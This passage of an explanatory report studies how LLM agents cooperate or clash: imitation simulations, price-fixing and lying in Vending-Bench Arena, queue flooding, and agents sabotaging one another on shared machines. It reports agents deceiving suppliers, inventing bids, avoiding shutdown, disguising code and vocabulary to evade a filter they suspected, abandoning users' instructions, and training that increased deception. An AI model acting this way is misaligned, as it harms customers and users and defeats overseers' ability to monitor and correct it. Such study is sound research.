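Here π is a user's payoff, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. Willis and colleagues set β to 1. A user then copies a peer who earned 0.5 more with probability 0.62 and one who earned 0.5 less with probability 0.38. Many users therefore copy peers who earned less, but the small bias towards better earners adds up over 2,000 generations.

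A user who switches to another model and attitude gets a new strategy drawn from those written for that combination. The assumption is that people can find out which assistant a friend uses, but not exactly how it plays. Occasional random changes keep every combination available.

The table shows the average outcome over the last 100 generations. Welfare runs from 0 per cent, the lowest total payoff possible in the game, to 100 per cent, the highest.

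| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |

Groups of 64 did badly in all three games. Their score of 23 per cent in the collective-risk game is slightly below the 24 per cent they would have scored if every agent had defected. Universal defection scores above zero because the worst possible outcome is for almost enough agents to contribute.

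The larger groups still did much worse in every game when the strength of selection, β, was set to 0.25 or 4. Because the rule multiplies β by the payoff gap, raising all the payoffs tenfold would have the same effect as raising β tenfold. Han and colleagues note that higher stakes therefore help defectors spread under this rule. In their experiment, however, language models played like constant defectors less often as the stakes rose.

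### Why group size matters

The equations of the commons game determine what a defector gains at each group size. A full stock holds 4 units per agent, so 16 units for 4 agents and 256 for 64. A cooperating agent takes half of an equal share of the stock, and a defector takes a whole share. If R units remain and the full stock is K, the stock grows to R + 2R(1 − R/K), up to a limit of K. When everyone cooperates, half the stock remains and grows back completely.

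If one of four agents defects, it takes 4 units instead of 2. That leaves 6 units, which grow to 13.5. If one of 64 defects, 126 units remain and grow to about 254. The stock ends up 2 to 2.5 units short in both cases, but in the larger group 64 agents share the shortfall.

The last three rows of the table below follow the same equations for 20 rounds, assuming that one agent always defects and the others always cooperate.

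| | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Defector's extra catch in the first round | 2 | 2 |
| Drop in a cooperator's catch in the next round | 0.31 | 0.016 |
| Each agent's total if all cooperate | 40 | 40 |
| Constant defector's total | 46 | 79 |
| Total for each of the others | 23 | 39 |

A defector in a group of four earns only 15 per cent more than it would if everyone cooperated, and only if the other three cooperate. Two constant defectors in a group that size would earn about 12 each. If constant defection and constant cooperation were the only strategies, a large population playing in random groups of four would settle at roughly one defector for every five cooperators. In groups of 64, defectors would earn more than cooperators in any mix, so copying successful agents would drive cooperation out.

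The strategies the models wrote are more complicated because they react to the stock and to the other agents. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If half the users have Collective assistants, one in sixteen groups of four is entirely Collective, and such groups can earn enough to attract imitators. A group of 64 is almost never entirely Collective.

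In the public goods game, larger groups also weaken the incentive to contribute, because the multiplier stays at 2. Willis and colleagues therefore changed group size and incentive at the same time. Raising the multiplier in proportion to group size would show whether group size alone makes cooperation harder.

### Which assistants spread

In the commons game with groups of four, selection favoured Gemini more than it favoured either the Collective or the Selfish attitude. Gemini ended up with 84 per cent of users, split almost evenly between the two. When Willis and colleagues raised β to 4, Selfish Gemini had 87 per cent of users and the Collective share fell to 12 per cent, yet welfare rose to 94 per cent. Gemini's Selfish strategies preserved the stock well in small groups, so a population of "selfish" assistants doesn't necessarily overuse a resource.

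Gemini did much worse in large groups, even without selfish instructions. When all 64 agents used its Collective strategies, they achieved only half the possible welfare in the commons game, while Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies did well.

In the other two games, GPT's Selfish strategies spread most in groups of 64, reaching 65 per cent of users in the public goods game and 80 per cent in the collective-risk game. A typical one for the public goods game defects in the first round and cooperates only after at least half of the other agents have cooperated for two rounds in a row. If every agent plays this way, cooperation never starts. Gemini's Selfish strategies were much more likely to cooperate in the first round, which Willis and colleagues consider a key reason Gemini did well in groups of its own copies.

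The wording of the instruction also affected the strategies. For all three models, the commons game strategies written for the word "collective" were closer to the Selfish strategies than to those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

### When copying preserves cooperation

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) had found much better results for pairs. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. Twelve players, four with each attitude, all played one another. The simulation then picked a player to copy, favouring high earners, and put the copy in place of a player chosen at random. It repeated this until only one attitude was left.

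If attitude made no difference, aggression would take over in a third of runs. With the ordinary prompt, it took over in 14 per cent of runs for ChatGPT-4o and 4 per cent for Claude. When eight of the twelve starting players were aggressive, these figures rose to 66 and 36 per cent. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 1.81 points a round against each other, while its cooperative strategies earned 1.55 against the aggressive ones, so a small cooperative minority would have struggled to spread.

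Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the test with four newer models and three prompts. From an even start, aggression took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs when every move was carried out as chosen, and in 14 to 40 per cent when each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed. With these random reversals and an aggressive majority at the start, aggression took over in from 52 per cent of runs (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 77 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

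Zúñiga Bolívar does not explain why these results look so much better than those for large groups. A likely reason is that a player in a pair can retaliate against the one partner who defected. In an anonymous group of 64, it can retaliate only by no longer cooperating with anyone, which also hurts the agents that cooperated.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether reputation could replace retaliation in sustaining cooperation. Twelve agents took turns giving away part of their resources, and each recipient got double what the donor gave up. No two agents met twice, but donors could see how the recipient had recently treated someone else. After each game, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

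Over ten generations, cooperation rose on average among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents and showed no reliable trend among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. Cooperation rose in only three of the five Claude runs. In those three, agents gave away 50 to 54 per cent of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity for cooperation to grow, but five runs are too few to establish this.

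The models, rather than selection, may have caused these trends by shifting the strategies each time they rewrote them. In the best Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's newcomers were often less generous. A control with random survivors, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues used, would test whether selection mattered.

Copying can also favour cooperation when agents can read each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) simulated populations drawn from eight simple programs. When the code was fully visible, every population ended up cooperating, although universal defection was also an equilibrium.

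### Limits of the simulations

The results for large groups depend partly on the researchers' instructions to be selfish. These made up half of the available instructions, and random changes kept reintroducing them. Huynh and colleagues avoided this in their collective-risk game by applying the same imitation rule to five models that had not been told to be selfish.

When the whole population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually paid nothing in the last round, because whoever pays least within a group always earns most. At 90 per cent risk, groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games with copying, compared with 76 per cent when models were picked at random. When a population of 30 played in random groups of six and the risk was at least 50 per cent, copying instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which pays exactly its fair share. Qwen still earned more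 than its own groupmates, but its groups often failed, and users could now see other groups that had done better. Copying can therefore drive out cooperation even if nobody asks for selfishness, but this is less likely when users look beyond their own group. These results changed when selection was weak or when one of the models was missing.

The other simplifications in the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues could matter as much. Their agents follow fixed code, so they can react to events within a game but can't revise a failing strategy. With only two actions, they can't offset a defector by taking slightly less. They also can't talk, and talking helped people most in Ostrom's experiments. The simulated users have no loyalty to a product and can switch freely. They see one another's payoffs but don't look into why everyone's payoffs are falling, which real users of a failing service probably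 would.

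## Do agents competing in a market abandon their constraints?

Some agents abandon their constraints when they compete. In simulated markets, agents running on several Claude models fixed prices, lied to suppliers and broke agreements, and one running on GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. But GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices, even though it competed under the same rules as models that did. Competition can't be the whole explanation, and a model's training also seems to matter.

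A constraint is a limit on an agent's conduct set by its instructions, its training or an agreement it has made. A seller may have to be honest with its customers and keep its promises to its rivals. These constraints can conflict, because some promises between rivals harm customers.

### When restraint is a cartel

Sellers who avoid undercutting each other benefit at their customers' expense, unlike fishers, who all benefit when they limit their catch because the fish stock lasts. Rival sellers that agree on prices form a cartel, which competition law generally forbids.

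Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a case from a simulation in which three agents sold drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15. The other two agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose that customers buy 90 bottles a day at any of these prices and always choose the cheapest seller.

| Prices | Sol's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit | Customers' daily bill |
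|---|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 | $193.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $57.60 | $0 | $192.60 |
| All charge $1.51 after a price war | $0.30 | $0.30 | $135.90 |

In a commons game, Sol's price cut would count as defection. The cut did break a promise, but customers could save up to $57.60 a day if it started a price war. A high rate of cooperation between sellers can therefore be a bad result.

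Sellers that meet repeatedly can sustain a cartel for the same reason that players can sustain contributions in a repeated public goods game. Suppose n sellers split a profit of P equally each round. A seller that undercuts the rest takes almost all of P once, and then everyone sells at cost and earns nothing. With a discount factor of δ, keeping to the cartel is worth P/(n(1 − δ)) to each seller, which is at least P when δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. That threshold is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight, so cartels should be harder to sustain in markets with more sellers.

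### Fixing prices with and without talking

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Each agent aimed to maximize its own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price of 10. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By round three, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

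When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed them. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices don't prove it. Sellers in a price war would also end up charging the same price, just above 10, and copies of one model tend to make the same choices. Collusion would have kept prices well above 10, but Anthropic doesn't report how high they were.

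In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the prompt affected how far prices rose above that level.

Price-fixing of this kind is a response to incentives, since the agents were pursuing profit and high prices increased it. It is also the opposite of a coordination failure, because the sellers coordinated successfully and customers, who had no say, paid the higher prices.

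### Vending-Bench Arena

The company Andon Labs tests how AI agents behave when they run businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's main test, in which a model manages a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of which try to cheat it. According to TechFeed, each model starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance.

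In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade, transfer money and report a competitor for unfair behaviour. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option. In the July 2026 round, the agents knew that their competitors were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 quotes the system prompt, the standing instructions given to every agent. The prompt tells each agent that the others are its competitors and that it should aim to "outperform them and maximize your profits relative to theirs". The agents that earn the most by the end of the year may continue, and the rest face shutdown. *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company, quotes the same wording from the test of Claude Mythos Preview.

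This goal makes cartels less attractive than ordinary profit-seeking would. If three equal sellers raise their prices together, they all earn more but none of them gets ahead. An agent that cares only about its rank should persuade its rivals to charge a high price and then undercut them, as Sol did.

The table summarizes what Andon Labs reports about models it tested before July 2026.

| Model | Price-fixing | Other conduct |
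|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Formed cartels | Lied about paying refunds, used control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined cartels, but less often | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Proposed cartels | Lied to a supplier, planned to make a rival dependent on it |
| GPT-5.5 | Never accepted an invitation | Not described |

Some of the lies were profitable. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 told a supplier it was a loyal customer that bought from nobody else, although it was also ordering from the supplier's competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40 per cent.

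Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes one case in which Opus 4.8 joined a cartel. The model considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the rules didn't forbid coordinating prices, and then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It also frequently threatened to start a price war against agents that broke such agreements.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena runs in which Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and proposed every cartel. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, so the difference is only suggestive.

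Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal. The higher volume doesn't fully explain the difference, because the share of its emails that tried to coordinate prices was more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

### The July 2026 round

In July 2026, Andon Labs ran an Arena round with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table combines approximate balances from TechFeed with counts of broken agreements from Vending Times (2026).

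| Model | Final balance | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | $3,200 | 1 |

Vending Times reports that Opus 5 won with a balance of $11,182, but according to TechFeed, that figure was its average when it ran a business without competitors.

Opus 5 broke the most agreements, but the counts don't show how many agreements each model made. A model that made thirty and broke eleven would be more reliable than one that made two and broke both. The counts also don't show who was harmed. Breaking a price-fixing agreement can help customers, while failing to deliver goods that a rival has paid for benefits only the agent that cheated.

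TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports other conduct that is easier to judge: Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says that the model shows "no new concerning alignment properties". This is compatible with the Arena results, because earlier Claude models had behaved similarly. A comparison with earlier models can therefore be reassuring even when a known problem remains.

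### The profit goal and the simulation

The system prompt pushes agents to compete hard. It sets a relative goal and threatens shutdown, and the passage Anthropic quotes doesn't mention honesty or the law. An agent that lies to a supplier under this prompt may have interpreted its instructions as requiring it to lie.

But the models responded to the same kind of pressure very differently. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel and still finished ahead of Fable 5, as did Opus 4.8. Proposing cartels therefore wasn't necessary for success, at least in those five runs. Researchers could rerun the Arena without the threat of shutdown, or with an added instruction to obey competition law, to find out how much the prompt contributes.

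The agents may also have misbehaved because they knew they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered not refunding a customer because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". If it misbehaved only because it believed nobody would get hurt, it might behave better in a real business. But this is weak reassurance, because an agent could mistake a real business for a simulation.

Fable 5's reasoning doesn't fully support this explanation either. In one run, it rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that it could present as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". An agent that believed its actions were harmless would have no obvious need for deniability, unless it feared penalties inside the simulation.

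The model also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The insurer and the customers were both fictional, so the model's belief that it was in a simulation didn't remove every constraint. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect, rather than conduct that does the most harm. Its training may instead have covered fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing, and one refusal isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

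Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude too, but apparently to avoid the consequences. It once reasoned that raising prices with a rival was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 argued that ethics and integrity mattered more than a short-term gain. An agent concerned about the consequences may collude once it concludes that nobody will punish it, as Opus 4.8 did when it decided that the rules allowed collusion.

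### Training on what audiences choose

Competition can also change a model through training. If a company keeps training its sales model on the pitches that customers choose, the model may become less honest even when the company prompts it to be truthful.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The prompts told them to stay truthful and keep to the source material.

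For each item, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people with different personalities commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked the models' messages on new items for falsehoods and other harmful content.

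El and Zou summarize the results in three pairs:

- 6.3 per cent more sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing.
- A 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric.
- 7.5 per cent more engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more promotion of harmful behaviour.

The first two pairs combine results from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3 per cent in sales produced only 5.7 per cent more misrepresentation, and the run that produced 14.0 per cent more misrepresentation gained 5.9 per cent in sales. The election gain comes from Llama, but the increases in disinformation and populism come from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 per cent. The social media figures all come from one run.

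The table shows all the results for training with text feedback. Gains are in percentage points above an even split with the untrained model, so a gain of 6.3 per cent in sales means simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3 per cent of the time. The other columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen: gain | Qwen: messages flagged | Llama: gain | Llama: messages flagged |
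|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

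The 14.0 per cent increase in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in a thousand, and it may not be real. GPT-4o checked Llama's pitches three times. In two of the checks, the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54 per cent, so the whole increase comes from the third. Qwen's social media posts are much stronger evidence, because the share containing disinformation nearly tripled after training and the measurements barely varied between checks. However, the same training made Llama's posts more accurate.

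The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by details such as age, education and income. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 per cent and populist rhetoric by 19 per cent, while election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

Still, training could make a model less honest without any intention to deceive. The audience sees only the messages, so a false claim that sounds good isn't penalized. After training, for instance, one pitch praised the "soft and flexible silicone material" of a watch case, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

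Real people also preferred the trained model's product descriptions, choosing them over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they judged the descriptions without using the products. El and Zou note that real customers can draw on outside knowledge and penalize made-up claims, which might reduce the effect. Training the same models on randomly chosen pitches would help show whether the audience's choices caused the changes or whether any further training would have.

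### Removing a kind of training from Claude

Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. The company therefore left this training out for Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs found no case of Opus 4.8 using the deceptive or power-seeking tactics of the earlier models. This suggests that the profit goal didn't make those tactics inevitable, since a similar model with the same goal mostly avoided them.

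Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price-fixing cartels in the Arena. Anthropic writes that Andon Labs saw no clear instances of the earlier concerning behaviour, but it is describing Vending-Bench 2, where a model has no competitors to collude with.

The comparison isn't a controlled experiment either, because successive models may differ in many ways besides the business training. Anthropic also doesn't say how much of the earlier conduct that training caused. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model identically except for the business training, then run both in the Arena.

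Opus 4.8 was also worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic attributes these weaknesses to the missing training.

Most of Opus 4.8's lost profit didn't come from its honesty, so the loss doesn't measure the cost of behaving ethically. Opus 4.8 paid a fraudster, which an honest business can refuse to do. It also left its machine mostly empty and charged more than its rivals even when sales stopped. Memory may have been part of the problem. At its highest reasoning setting, the model filled its working memory more quickly and had to summarize its notes more often, and it did much better at a lower setting.

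Anthropic said it was working on training that would restore business skills while keeping the model ethical. Less than two weeks later, it released Fable 5, which again lied to suppliers and proposed cartels. Anthropic doesn't say whether Fable 5 had any of the business training it had removed from Opus 4.8. If it did, that would support the explanation that this training led to the misconduct, but otherwise something else must have produced similar conduct. Despite this misconduct, Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench 2 at every reasoning setting.

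## What happens when agents share a working computer system?

Agents that share a working computer system have flooded it with requests, locked each other out and shut down each other's programs. In the lake game, the prompt explains the rules and mentions the other players. On a working system, agents may not know how much capacity there is, how many others are using it, or even that the others exist. These cases are closer to how people use agents, but it is harder to tell what caused the failures.

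### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system that could handle only so much traffic at once. The agents had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

Agents that share a computer system are in a situation similar to the overloaded online service that Willis and colleagues use as their example of a dilemma for AI assistants. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second, and the system picks a request at random whenever it has a free slot. Each agent gets a tenth of the slots. An agent that doubles its rate sends 2 of every 11 requests and gets 18 per cent of the slots, and it loses almost nothing by doing so. If all ten double their rates, each is back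 to a tenth, and the system has twice as much traffic. Sending more therefore benefits each agent whatever the others do, at least until the traffic slows the system down.

The agents may have been responding to this incentive, or they may not have thought about each other at all. In that case, they failed to foresee what would happen when the others wrote similar programs. Such programs commonly check repeatedly until a job goes through, which may do little harm when only one program does it. Anthropic presents the experiment as another case of copies of one model acting alike.

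The two numbers don't show how much work the flood of requests prevented. At 30 requests a second, one program sends 108,000 an hour, so ten programs would reach 2.4 million in a little over two hours. Anthropic doesn't report the number of agents, the length of the run or how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had taken turns. If the system could have accepted only about 117 jobs, the agents wasted requests but lost no jobs. If it could have accepted thousands, the requests blocked most of the jobs.

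The damage is also easier to undo than at the lake, because a queue recovers once the requests stop. In this respect, the queue is more like Ostrom's two-market game, which reset every round, than like a fishery that can collapse permanently.

### Working on the same code

Agents can also get in each other's way when they edit the same files. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game with a shared goal, forum and code repository. Agents submitted proposals to merge their changes into the main version of the game. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. For both models, the share of proposals merged fell steeply as the group grew.

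Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. This is a little like Hardin's remedy of dividing the pasture into private plots. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with real work on shared files. All the games were bad, so a high merge rate doesn't mean the agents did good work together.

This looks like a coordination failure, since the agents had the same goal and could talk, yet blocked each other. Lack of skill could also explain it, because combining two conflicting changes to a program is difficult even for an agent that is trying to cooperate.

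Sharing a system caused less trouble when agents didn't depend on each other's work. In another experiment, 45 Mythos Preview agents used a forum to coordinate a search for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The comparison favors the group, which wrote about four times as much text and could search more widely. In the areas that the separate agents searched, coordinated and separate agents found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of text.

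### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In Anthropic's next experiment, no amount of coordination could satisfy all the agents. Three copies of a model had to convert the same Python program, running on a machine they could all access, one into Rust, one into Go and one into TypeScript. At first, none of them knew about the others. Each model played 120 four-hour episodes.

All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. They shut down each other's programs, blocked each other's access and disguised their own code. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four types:

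- Force: one agent settled the conflict by locking the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents gave up.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on after four hours.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026), a post by a company that sells code-checking software, reports that episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force 61 and 60 per cent of the time, a difference of about one episode. Both older models also left dozens of conflicts unsettled, whereas Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled most of theirs within two hours.

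The 98 per cent includes some episodes in which a Mythos 5 agent first won by locking the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. It concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force more quickly.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) shows that a truce can also leave users without what they asked for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program run best. One Rust agent proposed such a contest because it expected to win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. As with the price-fixing in the same Anthropic report, the agents' cooperation harmed people who had no say in it. Other truces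 were better for users because the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in.

The agents' instructions gave them a reason to fight, since only one version could replace the original program. Mistaken beliefs seem to have made the fighting worse. The agents that made peace had realized that the others were following different instructions rather than attacking them. Anthropic suspects that the older models kept escalating because they didn't consider the others' goals. Researchers could test this by telling the agents at the start that two colleagues have conflicting instructions. If the sabotage stopped, mistaken beliefs would be the main cause. If it continued, the incompatible tasks would be enough to explain it.

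These percentages describe how conflicts end and don't measure how often they start. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that the researchers deliberately created the conflict and gave every agent full control of the shared machine, a combination it describes as rare in normal use. All the agents were Claude models working on one kind of task.

### An accidental conflict

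At least one such conflict started by accident, according to the system card that Anthropic published for Mythos 5 in June 2026. Agents were solving maths problems inside the company, and a fault in the software that ran them sometimes started several in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. Many of these agents shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some disguised their programs or launched decoys.

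An agent might have shut down the other copies to get more of the shared request limit for itself, as in a commons dilemma. It might also have been protecting its files, or have mistaken the other copies for leftovers from its own earlier work and tried to clean them up. Once the shutdowns began, each agent also had a reason to shut down the others before they could shut it down.

Some agents didn't realize that other agents were shutting them down. They wrongly blamed a safety filter that they thought was scanning their reasoning for forbidden words, so they started using what they called a "disguised vocabulary". A player in GovSim can't make this mistake, because a moderator announces what each player has caught.

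Anthropic calls such conflicts very rare and found only one when it monitored most of its internal use of the model. However, Anthropic doesn't report in the system card how often agents shared a directory without conflict. Conflicts could be rare because agents usually share peacefully or because they seldom end up in the same directory.

### Crawlers and public websites

Crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, have also overloaded shared systems outside AI companies. Crawlers competing for training data took down the small code-hosting sites that Willis and colleagues mention. The traffic resembled a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker overwhelms a site with requests, but the outages were accidental.

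In this case, the companies that ran the crawlers probably made the important choices. An ordinary crawler follows its operator's rules about which pages to fetch and how quickly, and need not involve a language model. Anthropic, for example, says that its crawler, ClaudeBot, follows standard practice on "robots.txt", a file in which a website's owner states whether crawlers may visit. The overloaded sites are therefore good evidence that competition for data can exhaust a shared resource, but they provide little evidence about how language-model agents behave.

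Obeying such files may not prevent overload either. A small site might cope with one crawler but fail when twenty companies send theirs in the same week, even if its owner has allowed each crawler.

When an AI assistant searches the web, the assistant rather than the user may choose how many pages to open, within limits its developer has set. Chopra writes in *How to Build Internet-Scale Agents* that a person checks 10 to 12 links to answer a question, while ChatGPT checks more than 200. Users have no reason to ask for fewer pages if they never see the ones the assistant opens.

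Chopra also estimates that the internet handles about 100 million requests a second across 200 million websites, an average of one request every two seconds per site. Most small sites must get far fewer. A single background program like those in Anthropic's queue experiment would send requests at 60 times that average rate.

Chopra also quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare as saying that Google crawled 6 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, OpenAI 250 and Anthropic 6,000. A company's ratio can be high because it crawls a lot or because few of its users click through to the original pages, so these figures don't show which company put the most load on websites. They do help explain why site owners might regard AI companies as free-riders, since the owners pay to serve the pages and get few readers in return.

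### Why the causes are harder to separate

Willis and colleagues use simple games to study what agents choose to do separately from how well they can operate a complicated system. On a real system, an agent's behavior depends on both. For example, an agent that floods a queue may be competing for places, or it may have written a bad program that doesn't wait longer after each refusal.

The games also have a known best outcome. In the lake game, researchers can compare a group's catch with the 50 tons a month that the fish can sustain. The reports on the queue, the maths agents and the crawlers don't give a comparable figure, so we can't say how much better the agents or companies could have done.

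Few studies yet fall between these extremes. *Agents of Chaos* presents case studies of agents that run continuously on an isolated server, with their own email accounts and a chat system. It notes that there is little evidence about which failures occur in practice when agents run this way.

The queue would be a good place to add experimental controls, because researchers can change its capacity and count every request. They could first run one agent alone. If it also sent 30 requests a second, the flooding would be a programming habit rather than a response to competition. They could then add more agents, first with enough capacity for all of them and later with too little. If each agent sent requests faster only when capacity was short, it would probably be competing for places in the queue. The researchers could also tell the agents how many others were using the queue and how much traffic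 it could handle. A large drop in requests would suggest that the agents had flooded the queue because they lacked this information.

A swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that testing a single agent might reveal the same worrying behaviour, but can't show how a larger group would develop or what it would be able to do.

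## Which rules and institutions restore restraint?

Enforceable agreements have worked best. In the broadest comparison so far, contracts and neutral mediators moved selfish agents most of the way from universal defection to full cooperation, while reputation did much less. Letting agents punish each other has mostly worked poorly. Agents that could write and vote on their own laws managed a shared lake somewhat better, but only when the lake could feed them all.

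Remedies can also help identify why restraint failed. If a new rule changes what agents do while the model, its goal and its information stay the same, the old incentives or a lack of coordination were part of the problem. But many remedies change several things at once, which makes it harder to tell which cause mattered. A binding catch limit, for example, removes the reward for taking more, sets everyone's share and means agents no longer have to calculate how much to take.

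### Four remedies in the same games

After finding that selfishly instructed models mostly defected in one-round games, Tewolde and colleagues tried four changes to the rules with the same six models and four games:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent and see up to three past rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners every round and see how each new partner has behaved.
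- Mediation: a player can let a neutral mediator choose for it, following a plan that everyone has seen.
- Contracts: players agree on payments between them that depend on what each one does.

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation they achieved, where 0 per cent is the result if everyone defects. The last column shows this share after simulated users had repeatedly switched to better-earning models.

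| Rule | All models equally common | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | 32% | Not tested |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

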